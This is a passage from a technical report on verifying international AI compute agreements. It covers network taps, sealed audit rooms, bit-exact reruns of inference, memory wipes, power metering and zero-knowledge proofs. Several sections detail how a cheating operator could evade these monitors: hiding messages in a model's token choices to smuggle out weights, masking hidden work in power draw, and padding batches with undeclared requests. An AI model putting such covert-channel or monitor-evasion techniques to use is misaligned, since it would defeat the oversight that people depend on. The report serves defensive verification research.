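A training ban that leaves inference running would cost much less, because companies could keep selling access to their existing models. But Lucid Computing would require companies to run web searches and other tools outside the pods, and it expects serious disruption to research and fine-tuning.

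MIRI's researchers reply in their draft that nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, so a less restrictive rule might stop development too late. They also argue that waiting would let chips spread and give states time to build secret facilities. They would begin with confidence-building measures and add stricter limits as political support grew. Whether a government finds these limits acceptable depends mostly on how likely it thinks disaster is. The researchers consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable, but a government that put the chance at one in 100,000 could accept their reasoning about verification and still refuse to sign.

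States could also start with a blunt rule and relax it as verification improved. The drafters expect finer monitoring to allow more uses of AI with fewer inspections, and cite an estimate of two to five years to develop secure on-chip controls. But rivals that reject each other's chips may reject those controls too. They would then be left with a rule that allows fewer uses of AI and requires more inspections, unless they found another way to check what the machines were doing.

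## How can each side check the other with only the computers it trusts itself?

In 2026 Cankaya and co-authors published designs that would let a government check what a rival's machines are doing without relying on any chip that both governments trust. The designs are meant to enforce detailed rules that removing cables can't enforce, such as a ban on certain uses of an approved model.

Cankaya sums up the principle as "capture everything, challenge and audit random samples after". Recording is simple enough to run all the time, but judging the records is complicated, so it happens later, on a small sample, in a room that almost no information can leave.

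### One request, from the customer to the audit

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI model in a monitored data centre to summarise a contract. The request arrives encrypted, and the data centre's own equipment decrypts it. The request then passes through the gateway described earlier to a pod, which here means a group of a few hundred chips with no other permitted connection to the outside. The model's summary leaves through the same gateway.

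The gateway contains a network tap, which copies everything on the cable. The lawyer's request travels along the cable in small units called packets, mixed with other customers' questions, file transfers and maintenance commands. The tap takes the packets in groups, without sorting or interpreting them, computes a cryptographic commitment to each group and sends only the commitments to the verifier. Because the tap has one fixed task and runs no software, an attacker has little to exploit.

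The prover stores its own copy of the traffic, receives a copy of every commitment, and checks each commitment against that traffic. It also writes a manifest, which lists the commitments that cover each request. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each commitment covers 150 packets of one token each. If an answer of 120 packets comes just before one of 70, a single commitment covers all of the first answer and 30 packets of the second. The verifier doesn't have to trust the manifest, because an audit can expose a false entry.

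Three weeks later, the verifier picks some commitments at random, and one of them happens to cover the lawyer's summary. The verifier sends this commitment into the audit room, a sealed space inside the prover's data centre that holds at least three separately sourced computers. The prover has to supply the matching traffic and the details needed to rerun the request. Each computer then does the same work independently:

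- It recomputes the commitment from the traffic. If the result differs from the original, or the prover has no traffic to supply, the prover fails the challenge.
- It reruns the request to check that the declared model really gives that answer.
- It compares the request and the answer with the agreement's rules, for example whether the model is on an approved list and whether the use is forbidden.

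If the computers reach the same verdict, it leaves the room. For a compliant request, the verifier may receive only the commitment it asked about, marked as passed, and does not learn who the lawyer was or what was in the contract. If the verdicts differ, nothing leaves the room, and the two governments investigate.

Auditing old records also lets the verifier use better software than it had when the tap recorded them, so a cheater has to hide a violation from programs that nobody has written yet. But if the audit comes too late, the cheater may already have benefited from the violation.

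### What a commitment fixes and what it hides

Each commitment is a hash, a fixed-length code that a computer can calculate from any amount of data. Changing one letter of the data produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same code.

Nobody can run the calculation backwards to recover the data, but the verifier could try guessing. If a commitment covered a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier could compute all 200,000 possible codes and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a machine making 200 trillion guesses a second for a month could recover almost seven tokens of ordinary text. They would therefore put at least ten tokens in each packet, or cover about 100 packets with each commitment.

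The prover has to store far more data than the verifier. Cankaya and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. If the software wraps every token in about 200 bytes of packaging, the site sends out 40 gigabytes a second, or about 1,260 petabytes a year. Hard drives for a year's traffic would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data centre. This estimate is deliberately high, since software could recreate most of the packaging instead of storing it. If each commitment covers 150 packets, the verifier would need about 1.3 petabytes to store a year of commitments.

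### Whose suspicion each part answers

The verifier relies on the tap to record everything, while the prover worries that the tap will send out the prover's secrets. The fibre splitter on the tap's outgoing line lets the prover check whether the tap is sending anything extra.

A copy of the light may not be enough, because the tap's output could carry a hidden message in the exact timing of its signals or in properties of light that ordinary receivers do not detect. The prover therefore places its own relay on the line. The relay turns the light into an electrical signal and then sends new light on a schedule the prover chooses. This passes on the ones and zeros without the hidden variations in the original light.

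The prover could use the relay to alter or drop commitments. To catch this, another splitter after the relay returns a copy of the relay's output to the verifier's equipment, which compares it with what the tap sent. Cankaya has not settled how that equipment would raise an alarm. The alarm would have to get out of a building the prover controls, and an alarm line could also carry secrets. He suggests the tap could sign running summaries of its commitments, so the verifier would notice if any were missing.

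The verifier needs to send challenges into the audit room, and the prover needs to be sure that nothing comes back along the same line. They can use a one-way link, which has only a laser at the verifier's end and only a light detector at the room's end. The prover can also attach splitters to the link to check for light travelling in the wrong direction.

The gateway also has to stop the prover from smuggling out the results of secret work. A prover could encode them in packet fields whose values the sender may choose, or in the gaps between packets, so the gateway overwrites those fields and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Some fields need unpredictable numbers, because an outsider who could guess them might hijack the connection. If either government supplied these numbers alone, it could hide messages in them, so the two governments generate them together.

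Suppose the prover chooses 0110 and the verifier chooses 1010. They exchange commitments to their numbers, then reveal them. They write a 0 wherever the digits match and a 1 wherever they differ, which gives 1100. Neither can control the result, because each committed to its own number before seeing the other's.

The computers in the audit room process the prover's unencrypted data. The prover fears that the verifier's computer will leak the data, and the verifier fears that the prover's computer will approve everything. Cankaya therefore wants at least one computer that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. All the computers must produce the same result before it can leave the room. This prevents the verifier's computer from sending out a secret unless the others produce the same output, and prevents the prover's computer from approving a violation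 by itself. The prover's computer can still block a finding of a violation by producing a different result, but that would start an investigation, and the third party's computer could help show which result was wrong.

This protection fails if one flaw affects all the computers, so they should use different hardware, come from different suppliers, and share as little code as possible. Fast AI chips are hard to get from separate suppliers, so each side may have to rerun the work on chips it doesn't trust, with a simpler, trusted computer supervising them.

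The verifier's computer could also leak information by failing on purpose. If its output differs from the others', nothing leaves the room, but the missing output gives the verifier one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Ten such failures would reveal almost nothing about a model with trillions of bits of weights, but one could reveal whether a particular military unit uses the model. The governments would have to agree in advance how many failures to tolerate before investigating.

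### How many records must the verifier check?

The earlier formula for the chance that at least one of many witnesses makes a report also gives the chance of finding at least one violation in a random sample. If 0.1 percent of records conceal a violation, 3,000 challenges have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one.

| Random challenges | 1% of records conceal a violation | 0.1% | 0.01% |
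|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

The total number of records makes almost no difference to how many need checking. Cankaya uses the example of 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. A sample of 3,000 requests would be about one in 5.7 million. The average chip answers 85,000 requests a day, so one chip could repeat the 3,000 in less than an hour. Even if the checks needed 1,000 times as much computing, about 35 chips could finish them in a day.

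Deterrence may require even fewer challenges. In the earlier example, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection rose above one in three. If 0.1 percent of records concealed a violation, about 400 challenges would give that chance of detection.

But 0.1 percent of 17 billion is 17 million requests a day, and a cheater may need far fewer. If it made 170,000 forbidden requests a day, 3,000 daily challenges would have about a 3 percent chance of catching at least one each day, and a 95 percent chance over 100 days. If the cheater needed only one forbidden answer, the verifier would almost certainly miss it. Random sampling is therefore suited to catching large or sustained violations, and a rule that a single request can break needs some other check.

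These figures hold only if the violation shows in the record and every check recognises it. If checks recognised only half of the violations, 3,000 challenges would have a 78 percent chance of success, and the verifier would need about 6,000 to get back to 95 percent. Checks should be reliable at detecting an unapproved model, because rerunning the request on the declared model would usually give a different answer. They will be less reliable at detecting a forbidden purpose, which requires a judgement about what the customer wanted. Challenges cannot find a violation that leaves no trace in the record.

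### What the record can miss

Instructions for a secret job could come in disguised as an ordinary request. Cankaya acknowledges in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that the gateway can't easily rewrite customers' questions without changing their meaning. The design therefore relies on making it hard to get the results out.

The model's own answers are the largest remaining route for hidden messages. A model often picks at random among several likely words, and a prover could use those choices to encode data. Rerunning the request limits this freedom, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that small differences between runs still leave room for about 0.1 bits per token. At 200,000 fully used chips, that is about 40 million bits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. They describe this as the worst case. The remedy is to make reruns match exactly.

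In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya roughly estimates that a well-designed gateway might let out only about 100 bits a second of hidden data. At that speed, the same model would take about 2,500 years to get out, but roughly 490,000 tokens of text, as much as several novels, could still get out each day. So the gateway could stop a state from secretly moving a model out of the building, but not from secretly reading the model's answers. Nobody has tested the estimate against real data centre traffic, and Cankaya calls this the most important unknown in deciding whether taps at the edge are enough.

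The protection a tap gives also depends on how many chips it surrounds. At the speed assumed earlier, a single pod of 256 chips would take 31 years to reach the example ceiling of 10²⁶ operations. A site with 200,000 chips behind one tap could reach it in about two weeks without sending anything past the tap. Small pods therefore give much better protection, but they are practical mainly for inference. Large-scale training needs constant traffic between pods, so the verifier would have to either tap those links or let one tap surround more chips.

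The links inside a data centre are harder to tap than the few cables that leave it. They carry far more data and tolerate less delay, so Cankaya would record only random samples of the traffic between chips. He estimates that these taps would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the data centre's price, compared with less than 0.01 percent for taps on the cables that leave it. Many short links are copper, and a glass splitter cannot copy an electrical signal. Google connects more than 9,000 of its AI chips in one group, and a tap between groups would miss a training run inside one. At the speed used earlier, 9,000 chips would reach the example ceiling in less than 11 months.

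A tap at the edge of a data centre also covers its links to other data centres, but the designs assume that most of the traffic there is text for customers. Two sites that train a model together exchange gradients, which the verifier can check only by rerunning part of the training. At the 100 billion bytes a second estimated earlier for DeepSeek-R1, a year's record would take up about 3,200 petabytes, two and a half times as much as the customer traffic of the 100,000-chip site. The governments could instead treat both sites as one and leave the link untapped, but guards would then have to protect the whole cable.

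The verifier can narrow these gaps by comparing the recorded work with what the chips could have done. If the record accounted for all but 1 percent of the capacity of a 200,000-chip site, the missing part would equal 2,000 chips, which would take about four years to reach the example ceiling. This check works only if the record accounts for almost all the traffic. Cankaya asks engineers how realistic that is, since much of the traffic comes from maintenance and administration.

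### A data centre that both sides build

Harack and colleagues propose running the checks in a neutral data centre that the states build and guard together. The prover's own data centres would still produce commitments to their work. The prover would later bring the matching data to the neutral site, and the verifier would bring its secret tests.

The choice between one neutral site and an audit room at each data centre depends partly on how many places the states can guard. A state with 50 monitored data centres would need 50 audit rooms, and a leak from any of them could expose model weights or customers' data. One neutral site would be easier to guard well, but it would hold secrets from all over the country. The data would also have to travel there, whereas Cankaya requires that confidential data never leave the prover's site, even when encrypted.

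The rivals could also combine the two proposals by putting each side's computers in a neutral building, so they would not need processors that both accept. Cankaya considers a similar arrangement, in which several data centres share one audit facility, but notes that this would require a secure way to move the data.

The comparison is more even when tests are secret. Every computer in the audit room, including the prover's, receives the same inputs. If the verifier submits a secret test of weapons knowledge, the room has to keep the test from the prover as reliably as it keeps the model from the verifier, even though the room is in the prover's own building. A neutral site would give the verifier more confidence that its test stayed secret.

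If the state hosting the neutral site left the agreement, it could seize the computers and any data left on them. Harack and colleagues list location among the choices that could decide whether states accept an agreement, and they recommend research on how to build such a site. With an audit room, the prover could seize the verifier's computer, but the prover's own data would already be in its own country.

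### Targets, estimates and working parts

Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. He also wants states to be able to install it within weeks or months, using parts that suppliers can already make in quantity. Nobody has shown that a complete system could meet these targets.

Cankaya's more detailed estimate for the taps at the edge is that a site with 200,000 chips would need about 150 programmable chips and 300 optical transceivers, even with 100 times the expected customer traffic. The parts would cost $885,000, or about 0.01 percent of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. Cankaya's figure leaves out storage, audit rooms, engineers and guards. At a site of that price, the 1 percent target would allow $93 million for everything. Storing a year of traffic from 200,000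 chips would cost about €45 million at the earlier rate, so storage alone could take roughly half the budget unless the prover compressed the data.

As of April 2026, the gateway existed only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while the 100,000-chip site would send out about 320 billion, some 8,000 times as many. Cankaya and colleagues expect dedicated hardware to close this gap, because commercial devices already process traffic at such speeds. Most of the individual parts have working relatives:

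| Part | What already exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Germany's stock exchange has used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its traffic | A version tested against a hostile government |
| Device that overwrites free fields | Researchers have built one from a programmable network switch | A version with fixed circuits, checked by both sides |
| Computers that must agree | Aircraft and railways use them to catch faults | A version that withstands deliberate attacks by one of the parties |
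| Sealed room | Governments have secure rooms for classified work | Cheaper protection that suits whole data centres |

The system may fail even if each part works on its own. For example, a splitter divides the light, so each receiver gets a weaker signal, and the engineering firm Amodo Design is studying whether the fastest links can tolerate this. Future chips may also encrypt traffic inside the data centre with keys that even the operator cannot read. The prover could then store the traffic but could not show the audit room what it contained.

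### Guards, power lines and hidden sites

The designs rely on extensive physical security instead of trust in chips. Cankaya would have guards or sensors continuously monitor the building's perimeter, the cables to the taps, everyone who enters, and the equipment they touch, to keep traffic from bypassing the gateway. Other sensors would detect suspicious radio and sound signals. Both sides would also inspect randomly chosen optical parts, and should be able to take one to a laboratory at short notice.

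This would be a heavy burden at a large site. By the earlier estimate, a cluster of 100,000 chips is interrupted about every half hour, and many of the interruptions need a technician. Someone would have to watch each repair to make sure the technician did not add a cable or carry out a storage drive. The audit room is much smaller, perhaps three racks of equipment, but needs stricter protection. The prover may also insist that inspectors come from different backgrounds and watch one another, in case the verifier has recruited one of them.

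Power lines can carry hidden signals too. Filters that block these signals already exist for secure government rooms, but manufacturers make them in small numbers, mostly by hand. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold secret communication below a few thousand bits a second than to eliminate it. But that limit is higher than the 100 bits a second he estimated for the gateway, so a poorly filtered power line could become the easiest way to send data out secretly.

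Critics also note that the verifier must already know where the chips are. A government working with its own chipmakers could build a hidden data centre with no taps, and Cankaya and colleagues leave such sites outside the scope of their design. Better taps at declared sites would give a cheater more reason to move its forbidden work to a hidden one.

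## How can a declared workload be confirmed without trusting the chip that ran it?

The simplest way to check a computation is to do it again. In the audit room, each side reruns a sample of the declared work on computers it trusts, so neither has to trust the chip that ran it originally. But even a chip that is working properly can give slightly different results for the same work, and if a verifier accepts small differences, a cheater can hide things in them.

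A rerun also tests only the work the prover declared. Researchers have looked for signs of undeclared work in the machine's outputs, memory and electricity use.

### Why the same work can give different results

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

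An AI chip adds up thousands of numbers in parallel. The software chooses the order of the additions partly according to the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip handles together. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured the effect on models that turn text into lists of numbers. On a GPU, changing the batch size altered the results by up to about 0.0000001 with 32-bit numbers and up to about 0.0001 with 16-bit numbers. One 8-bit format gave differences of up to 0.03. Repeating a 32-bit run without changing anything gave identical results.

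Such differences are usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one a language model picks. Because the model writes one token at a time, each based on the ones before it, the rest of the answer may then be completely different.

### Matching every bit

Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* tested whether a verifier could avoid these differences altogether. He rented several types of Nvidia chip and ran models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, mostly on inputs of about 10,000 tokens. He used two common programs for running models, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, without modifying them or switching on the settings that force repeatable results. Repeated runs matched exactly if he kept five things the same:

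- the type of chip
- the model's weights, in the same number format
- the software versions, including any custom code
- the way the chips divided the work
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size changes much from moment to moment, and the prover can record it as one whole number per step. Chips of the same type produced matching results. Nvidia's H100 and H200 also matched each other because they do arithmetic in the same way, but neither matched the older A100.

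The exceptions were some models whose weights developers had compressed into small whole numbers. For these, the software sometimes let different parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finished, which changed from run to run. One Qwen model gave repeatable results with one software routine but not with another, so a prover could often avoid the problem by choosing a repeatable routine.

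A verifier that rejects American chips may not want to rerun the work on one. Cankaya therefore wrote a program that imitates the rounding of Nvidia's chips on an ordinary CPU. It reproduced, bit for bit, an A100's complete pass through a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for inputs of 32 and 250 tokens. It also matched individual parts of the model on four types of chip, for inputs of up to 8,000 tokens. It failed on the H100 for inputs of 100 tokens, where Nvidia's software used a proprietary routine and about 38 percent of the values in one step did not match. Cankaya had to probe real Nvidia chips to build the program, but a verifier can run it without one.

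Imitating a GPU on CPUs is slow, but the verifier needs to rerun only a random sample of requests. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, rerunning 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each takes about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which three fast server CPUs could do in a day. Cankaya would allow at least ten times as many CPUs to imitate a GPU, which makes about 30. Checking 32,000 requests of 100,000 tokens each per day would take about 4,600 CPUs. Either way, the verifier would need little computing capacity compared with the data centres under inspection.

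The program covers only inference. Training is harder to repeat because its software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, reports that forcing repeatable results added 1.6 to 8.2 percent overhead when training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s. That overhead would be acceptable, but large models often need several chips to share the work of a single layer, and the existing repeatable settings then reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64 to 89 percent. The paper proposes new software to avoid this loss. Cankaya is more optimistic about training in general, because DeepSeek already prefers repeatable methods for its largest models.

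### What a tolerance can hide

If exact matching is impractical, the verifier can accept results that are close enough. But a prover could then declare eight requests at a time and secretly run four more in the same batch, and the declared answers would still look right.

When Cankaya reran work from an A100 on an H100, the change of chip made the results slightly different. Changing the batch size as well made the difference only 1.08 times as large, too little to stand out. Switching the model to another compression format made it about 27 times as large. A check that reruns the work on a different chip and allows for small differences could therefore catch a prover that had swapped the model's format, but not one that had added requests to the batch.

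An exact rerun has a better chance of exposing the extra four requests, because a chip handling 12 often adds numbers in a different order from one handling eight. But some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results. When the models read inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size made no difference to the results, so a prover could hide extra work among long documents.

Newer software may completely remove the clue that rounding gives about batch size. DeepSeek designed its V4 models to give the same results at any batch size, which makes reruns easier but also means that added requests leave no trace in the answers. Cankaya suggests an agreement could require software whose rounding depends on the batch size. Governments would have to choose that software carefully, because the programs he tested revealed the batch size only some of the time.

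### How much can an answer conceal?

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes to limit how much hidden information a data centre's outputs could carry, since secret work is less useful if its results cannot leave the building. All traffic would pass through a device much like the gateway, and the prover would have to show that a permitted computation predicts randomly chosen outputs well. A hidden message could then use only the part of the output that the permitted computation does not predict.

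For an answer of n tokens, the unexplained information in bits per token is

u = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ Pᵢ,

where Pᵢ is the probability that the permitted computation gives to the token that the prover actually sent in position i. A token that was certain to appear adds nothing, and a token with a probability of one half adds one bit.

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so a verifier could not fully predict the output from the model and prompt alone. However, the software generates its random choices from a starting number called a seed. A verifier that knows the seed can repeat those choices, leaving rounding as the only source of uncertainty about the next token.

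For example, the rerun might predict 980 tokens of a 1,000-token answer with certainty, while at the other 20 positions rounding could have tipped the choice either way between two tokens. The unexplained information is then 20 bits, or 0.02 bits per token. If the verifier rejects anything above that rate, every answer that passes must have a probability of at least 1 in 2²⁰. Because probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, at most 2²⁰ answers, about a million, can pass. Choosing among them lets the prover send at most 20 bits, slightly more than one free choice from a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. Without the check, the prover could choose freely at all 1,000 positions and send about 17,600 bits.

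In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) counted how many different tokens a verifier would have to accept at each position in a model's answer. They generated answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 chatbot prompts, using four open models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. Only about 2 percent of tokens fell at positions where rounding left more than one acceptable token.

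In tests on the 30-billion-parameter model, about 0.1 percent of correctly chosen tokens still received the highest possible suspicion score. To avoid constant false alarms, the researchers accepted a suspicious token if it was among the model's top eight choices. They counted each such token as three bits of possible hidden information, because a cheater could have picked any of the eight.

With this method, hidden messages could take up less than 0.5 percent of the 30-billion-parameter model's traffic. Someone trying to smuggle out a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would therefore need more than 200 days instead of one. The paper gives a false alarm rate of below 1 percent in its abstract and 0.01 percent in its list of results. A 1 percent rate would produce 100 times as many false alarms to investigate as a 0.01 percent rate.

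The result is encouraging, but a large data centre sends far more than a terabyte a day. At the 200,000-chip site described earlier, a leak of 0.5 percent could be enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in about three days. Even the 5 gigabytes a day that could leak in the researchers' example would hold about 2.5 billion tokens of secret answers, at two bytes per token.

Rinberg and colleagues also designed their experiment for a different opponent, a thief who had taken over a company's inference server. They could therefore assume a trustworthy log, a trustworthy verification server and no other way for data to leave the building. Under a treaty, the network taps, the audit room and the guards would have to provide these conditions. The researchers also point out that a determined cheater might find prompts that leave more choices open than ordinary ones do.

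Exact reruns would leave a prover little room to hide information in its outputs. If the verifier knows the seed and can reproduce the rounding, only one token is possible at each position, and the unexplained information falls to zero. A prover that chose the seed could still send a hidden message by trying 1,000 seeds and submitting whichever answer suited the message, which would convey about 10 bits per answer. The governments could prevent this by generating the seeds together, as they would the random numbers in the gateway.

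### Filling the memory with random numbers

A secret training run can continue for weeks without sending anything out, but it has to store its progress. For a model with a trillion parameters, this training state takes up at least 8 terabytes. The verifier can try to destroy the state by having the prover overwrite all of a machine's memory with random data, then checking that the data is there.

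The engineering firm Amodo Design has tested parts of this method, as samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*. In Amodo's version, the verifier sends a short random number, which the machine expands to fill its memory. This avoids sending all the random data over the network, which would take almost three hours on a typical fast link for a rack with 500 terabytes of storage. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and sets a strict time limit for each reply.

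The time limit works only if the machine cannot quickly recalculate what it should have stored. Otherwise a cheater could keep its secret data and work out the answers on demand. Amodo makes each stored value depend on many others through a long series of hashes, so that anyone who deleted a value would need at least 65,536 hashes to recalculate it. The CPU in its tests could calculate 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 in the assumed limit of one millisecond. A cheater with the same CPU would miss the deadline, but one that could hash 1.6 times as fast might meet it. A larger safety margin would make the wipe slower.

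Amodo first ran the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, where it overwrote more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of the attached drive. The engineers then tested it on a server with Nvidia H200s. samdorey estimates from the speeds measured there that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Disks are much slower. Filling a one-terabyte drive took about 95 minutes, and a system with 15 terabytes could take more than 24 hours. A weekly wipe would therefore use 0.4 percent of a machine's time if it covered only working memory, and 14 percent if it included the disks.

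Amodo has not yet published timings for the questions and replies themselves. The one-millisecond limit is also long enough for light to travel to a machine 100 km away and back, so a cheating prover could store the random data there and keep its secrets in local memory. To prevent this, the verifier would have to cut or monitor the outside cables during the wipe, or set a much shorter limit. Every machine on the site, including devices with their own memory such as network switches, also has to fill its memory at the same time. Otherwise, the prover could move the secret data from one machine to another.

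A small part of the memory always stays unwiped because it holds the software that carries out the wipe. samdorey expects this part to be less than a gigabyte, far too little to hold the state of a large training run.

A successful wipe shows that no large amount of hidden data survived it. The prover could still have done secret work before the wipe and could start again afterwards. But a site with 200,000 chips needs about two weeks to reach the example ceiling, so a weekly wipe would interrupt the run about halfway, as long as the taps kept the prover from sending the training state out and bringing it back.

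*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a less disruptive version that lets the chip carry on with its other work. The verifier stores a block of known data in the chip's fast memory and, at random moments, asks for a calculation that uses it. A slow reply suggests that the prover has moved the data elsewhere. This could show that the block still occupies its share of the memory, but not what the rest of the memory contains.

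### Comparing the electricity with the work

Every computation uses energy, so a verifier could measure a data centre's electricity use and compare it with what the declared work should require. A power meter is simple, and the verifier can build its own. Baker and colleagues included this method in one of their six layers of verification, together with reruns of declared work.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work a cheater could hide from such a meter. The total energy is

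E = (declared operations × energy per declared operation) + (hidden operations × energy per hidden operation) + overhead.

The meter measures only the energy, E, and the prover can change everything on the right side of the equation. On an Nvidia A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. Even within one 16-bit format, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Multiplying zeros, for example, uses less energy than multiplying varied numbers because it switches fewer transistors.

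A prover can exploit this by declaring work that might plausibly have used 2.19 picojoules per operation and running it on data that needs only 1.10. The difference can power hidden operations, which may use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so each declared operation can hide about 2.1 others. If the declared work takes up 42 percent of the machine's capacity, it can hide work equal to about 90 percent of capacity. Variation in the chip's idle power can hide another 26 percent.

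The hidden work can total 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity because the chip can run it in an 8-bit format, at twice the speed, in the remaining 58 percent of the time. Declaring more work would leave the prover less time for hidden operations, and declaring less would leave it less energy to cover them.

This is a worst case, and real schedules may not be able to reach it. But the researchers also built a working attack in which a cheating run used the same total energy as an honest run while hiding work equal to 41 percent of the machine's capacity.

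The verifier could rerun the declared work to learn how much energy it should have used, which could lower the worst case for hidden work to 34 percent. This would also require knowing the chip's clock speed, which affects the energy per operation, and no method for observing it is ready to use. Without the clock speed, the worst case stays at about 100 percent. If the verifier knew it and could also assume that the hidden work resembled two AI workloads the researchers measured, the worst case would fall to 7.1 percent. Ruling out the idle power of a cold chip would reduce it further to 5.9 percent.

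Even an uncertainty of 5.9 percent is too large to confirm that training stays under the ceiling. Among a million chips, it equals the work of 59,000, and about 7,900 could reach the ceiling within a year. The measurements also came from single A100s and relied on the chips' own energy counters. An outside meter would also measure the cooling system's energy use, which would add to the uncertainty.

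A verifier can learn more about what kind of work a chip is doing from the pattern of its power use than from the total. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's supply current with a Rogowski coil, a sensor that fits around a wire. He trained a detector only on the permitted activities, inference and idling, so it did not need examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time segments that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways.

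This is a strong result for a ban on training, but a state could secretly test other ways to disguise training. The detector also depends on good recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of its training data, the detector raised false alarms during 99.97 percent of idle time. That error is at least obvious, but if a prover slipped some training into the recordings, the detector might learn to accept it. The method is also not suited to finding secret inference, which could look much like permitted inference.

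### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check a calculation without seeing its data. The prover turns the calculation into a large set of equations that hold only if every step is right, and commits to the values in them. The verifier then tests the equations at random points that the prover could not predict, and a false calculation would almost certainly fail. The verifier can run these tests on its own computer, so the states would no longer need an audit room to rerun the work. Cankaya would prefer such proofs to his audit room if they became practical.

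Zero-knowledge proofs of AI workloads are so far very slow. In the comparison by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the largest models have 13 billion parameters. zkLLM takes under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model of that size. VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds on an A100 to prove one step of a limited form of fine-tuning, also at 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving a million steps would take almost eight years, and the largest training runs involve far bigger models.

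Existing systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU did. The proofs use exact whole numbers, so researchers first have to convert the model, and the result does not reproduce the chip's rounding. That may be acceptable when a customer wants to know which model gave an answer, but it is a more serious problem for a treaty that depends on establishing what a particular machine did.

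Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a whole training run would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the training itself, so proving one day of training would take the same machines almost 1,400 years. They propose proving only samples of the computation. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and training program in advance, and to selected intermediate results during the run. Network taps would record the traffic between machines. An auditor would then choose some steps at random, and the developer would rerun them and prove that samples of the arithmetic matched the commitments.

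They estimate this would add about 2 to 10 percent to the developer's costs, not counting the proofs, and that a working version could be ready in about three years. The estimate relies partly on the test with the 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The design still has 13 open problems and does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only part of their weights for each token. The low overhead is therefore still a research target, and the systems demonstrated so far are far too slow for frontier training.

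Even a perfect proof has limits. Kimpson and colleagues cite research showing that a "hollow" model can pass proofs of inference using little compute. A proof also covers only the calculation it describes, so a prover could do secret work on the same chips before or after that calculation.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it can show | What it depends on | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
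| Re-execution | The declared model gives the declared answer | A record of the chip type, software and batch size; a secure place for the rerun | About 30 CPUs for 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens a day | Exact for inference on several Nvidia chips; unproven for frontier training |
| Limits on unexplained output | How much hidden information the answers could carry | A complete traffic record, sampling the prover cannot predict, and no other way out | One pass through the model for each answer checked | Tests on models of up to 30 billion parameters; no complete system |
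| Memory challenges | No large store of hidden data survived the wipe | Replies too fast for the machine to recalculate the data or fetch it from elsewhere | An estimated 43 minutes for a GB200 tray, or over a day with disks | Demonstration on a small computer; partial tests on H200s |
| Power accounting | An upper limit on hidden work | Declared work that really ran; for tighter limits, reruns and a known clock speed | Meters, plus any reruns | Laboratory tests on A100s; too imprecise for the example ceiling |
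| Zero-knowledge proofs | The declared calculation is correct, without revealing its data | Sound cryptography and an accurate description of what the chip did | Under 15 minutes for one pass at 13 billion parameters | Demonstrated at 13 billion parameters; proposed for frontier training |

The most useful next step for a ceiling on training would be to make large training runs exactly repeatable with little overhead. The verifier could then check declared training by rerunning parts of it, and the proposed zero-knowledge system needs the same repeatability. Repeatability would also make power metering more useful, because the verifier must know that the declared work ran before treating unexplained energy use as a sign of hidden work. Until then, rivals can check what a model answered much more reliably than how a developer trained it.

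## How much does verification lose when one layer is compromised?

Every check described so far can fail. A witness may stay silent, a power meter is imprecise, and a tap misses data that leaves through another cable. Several weak checks could still support an agreement, but only if whatever defeats one leaves the others working.

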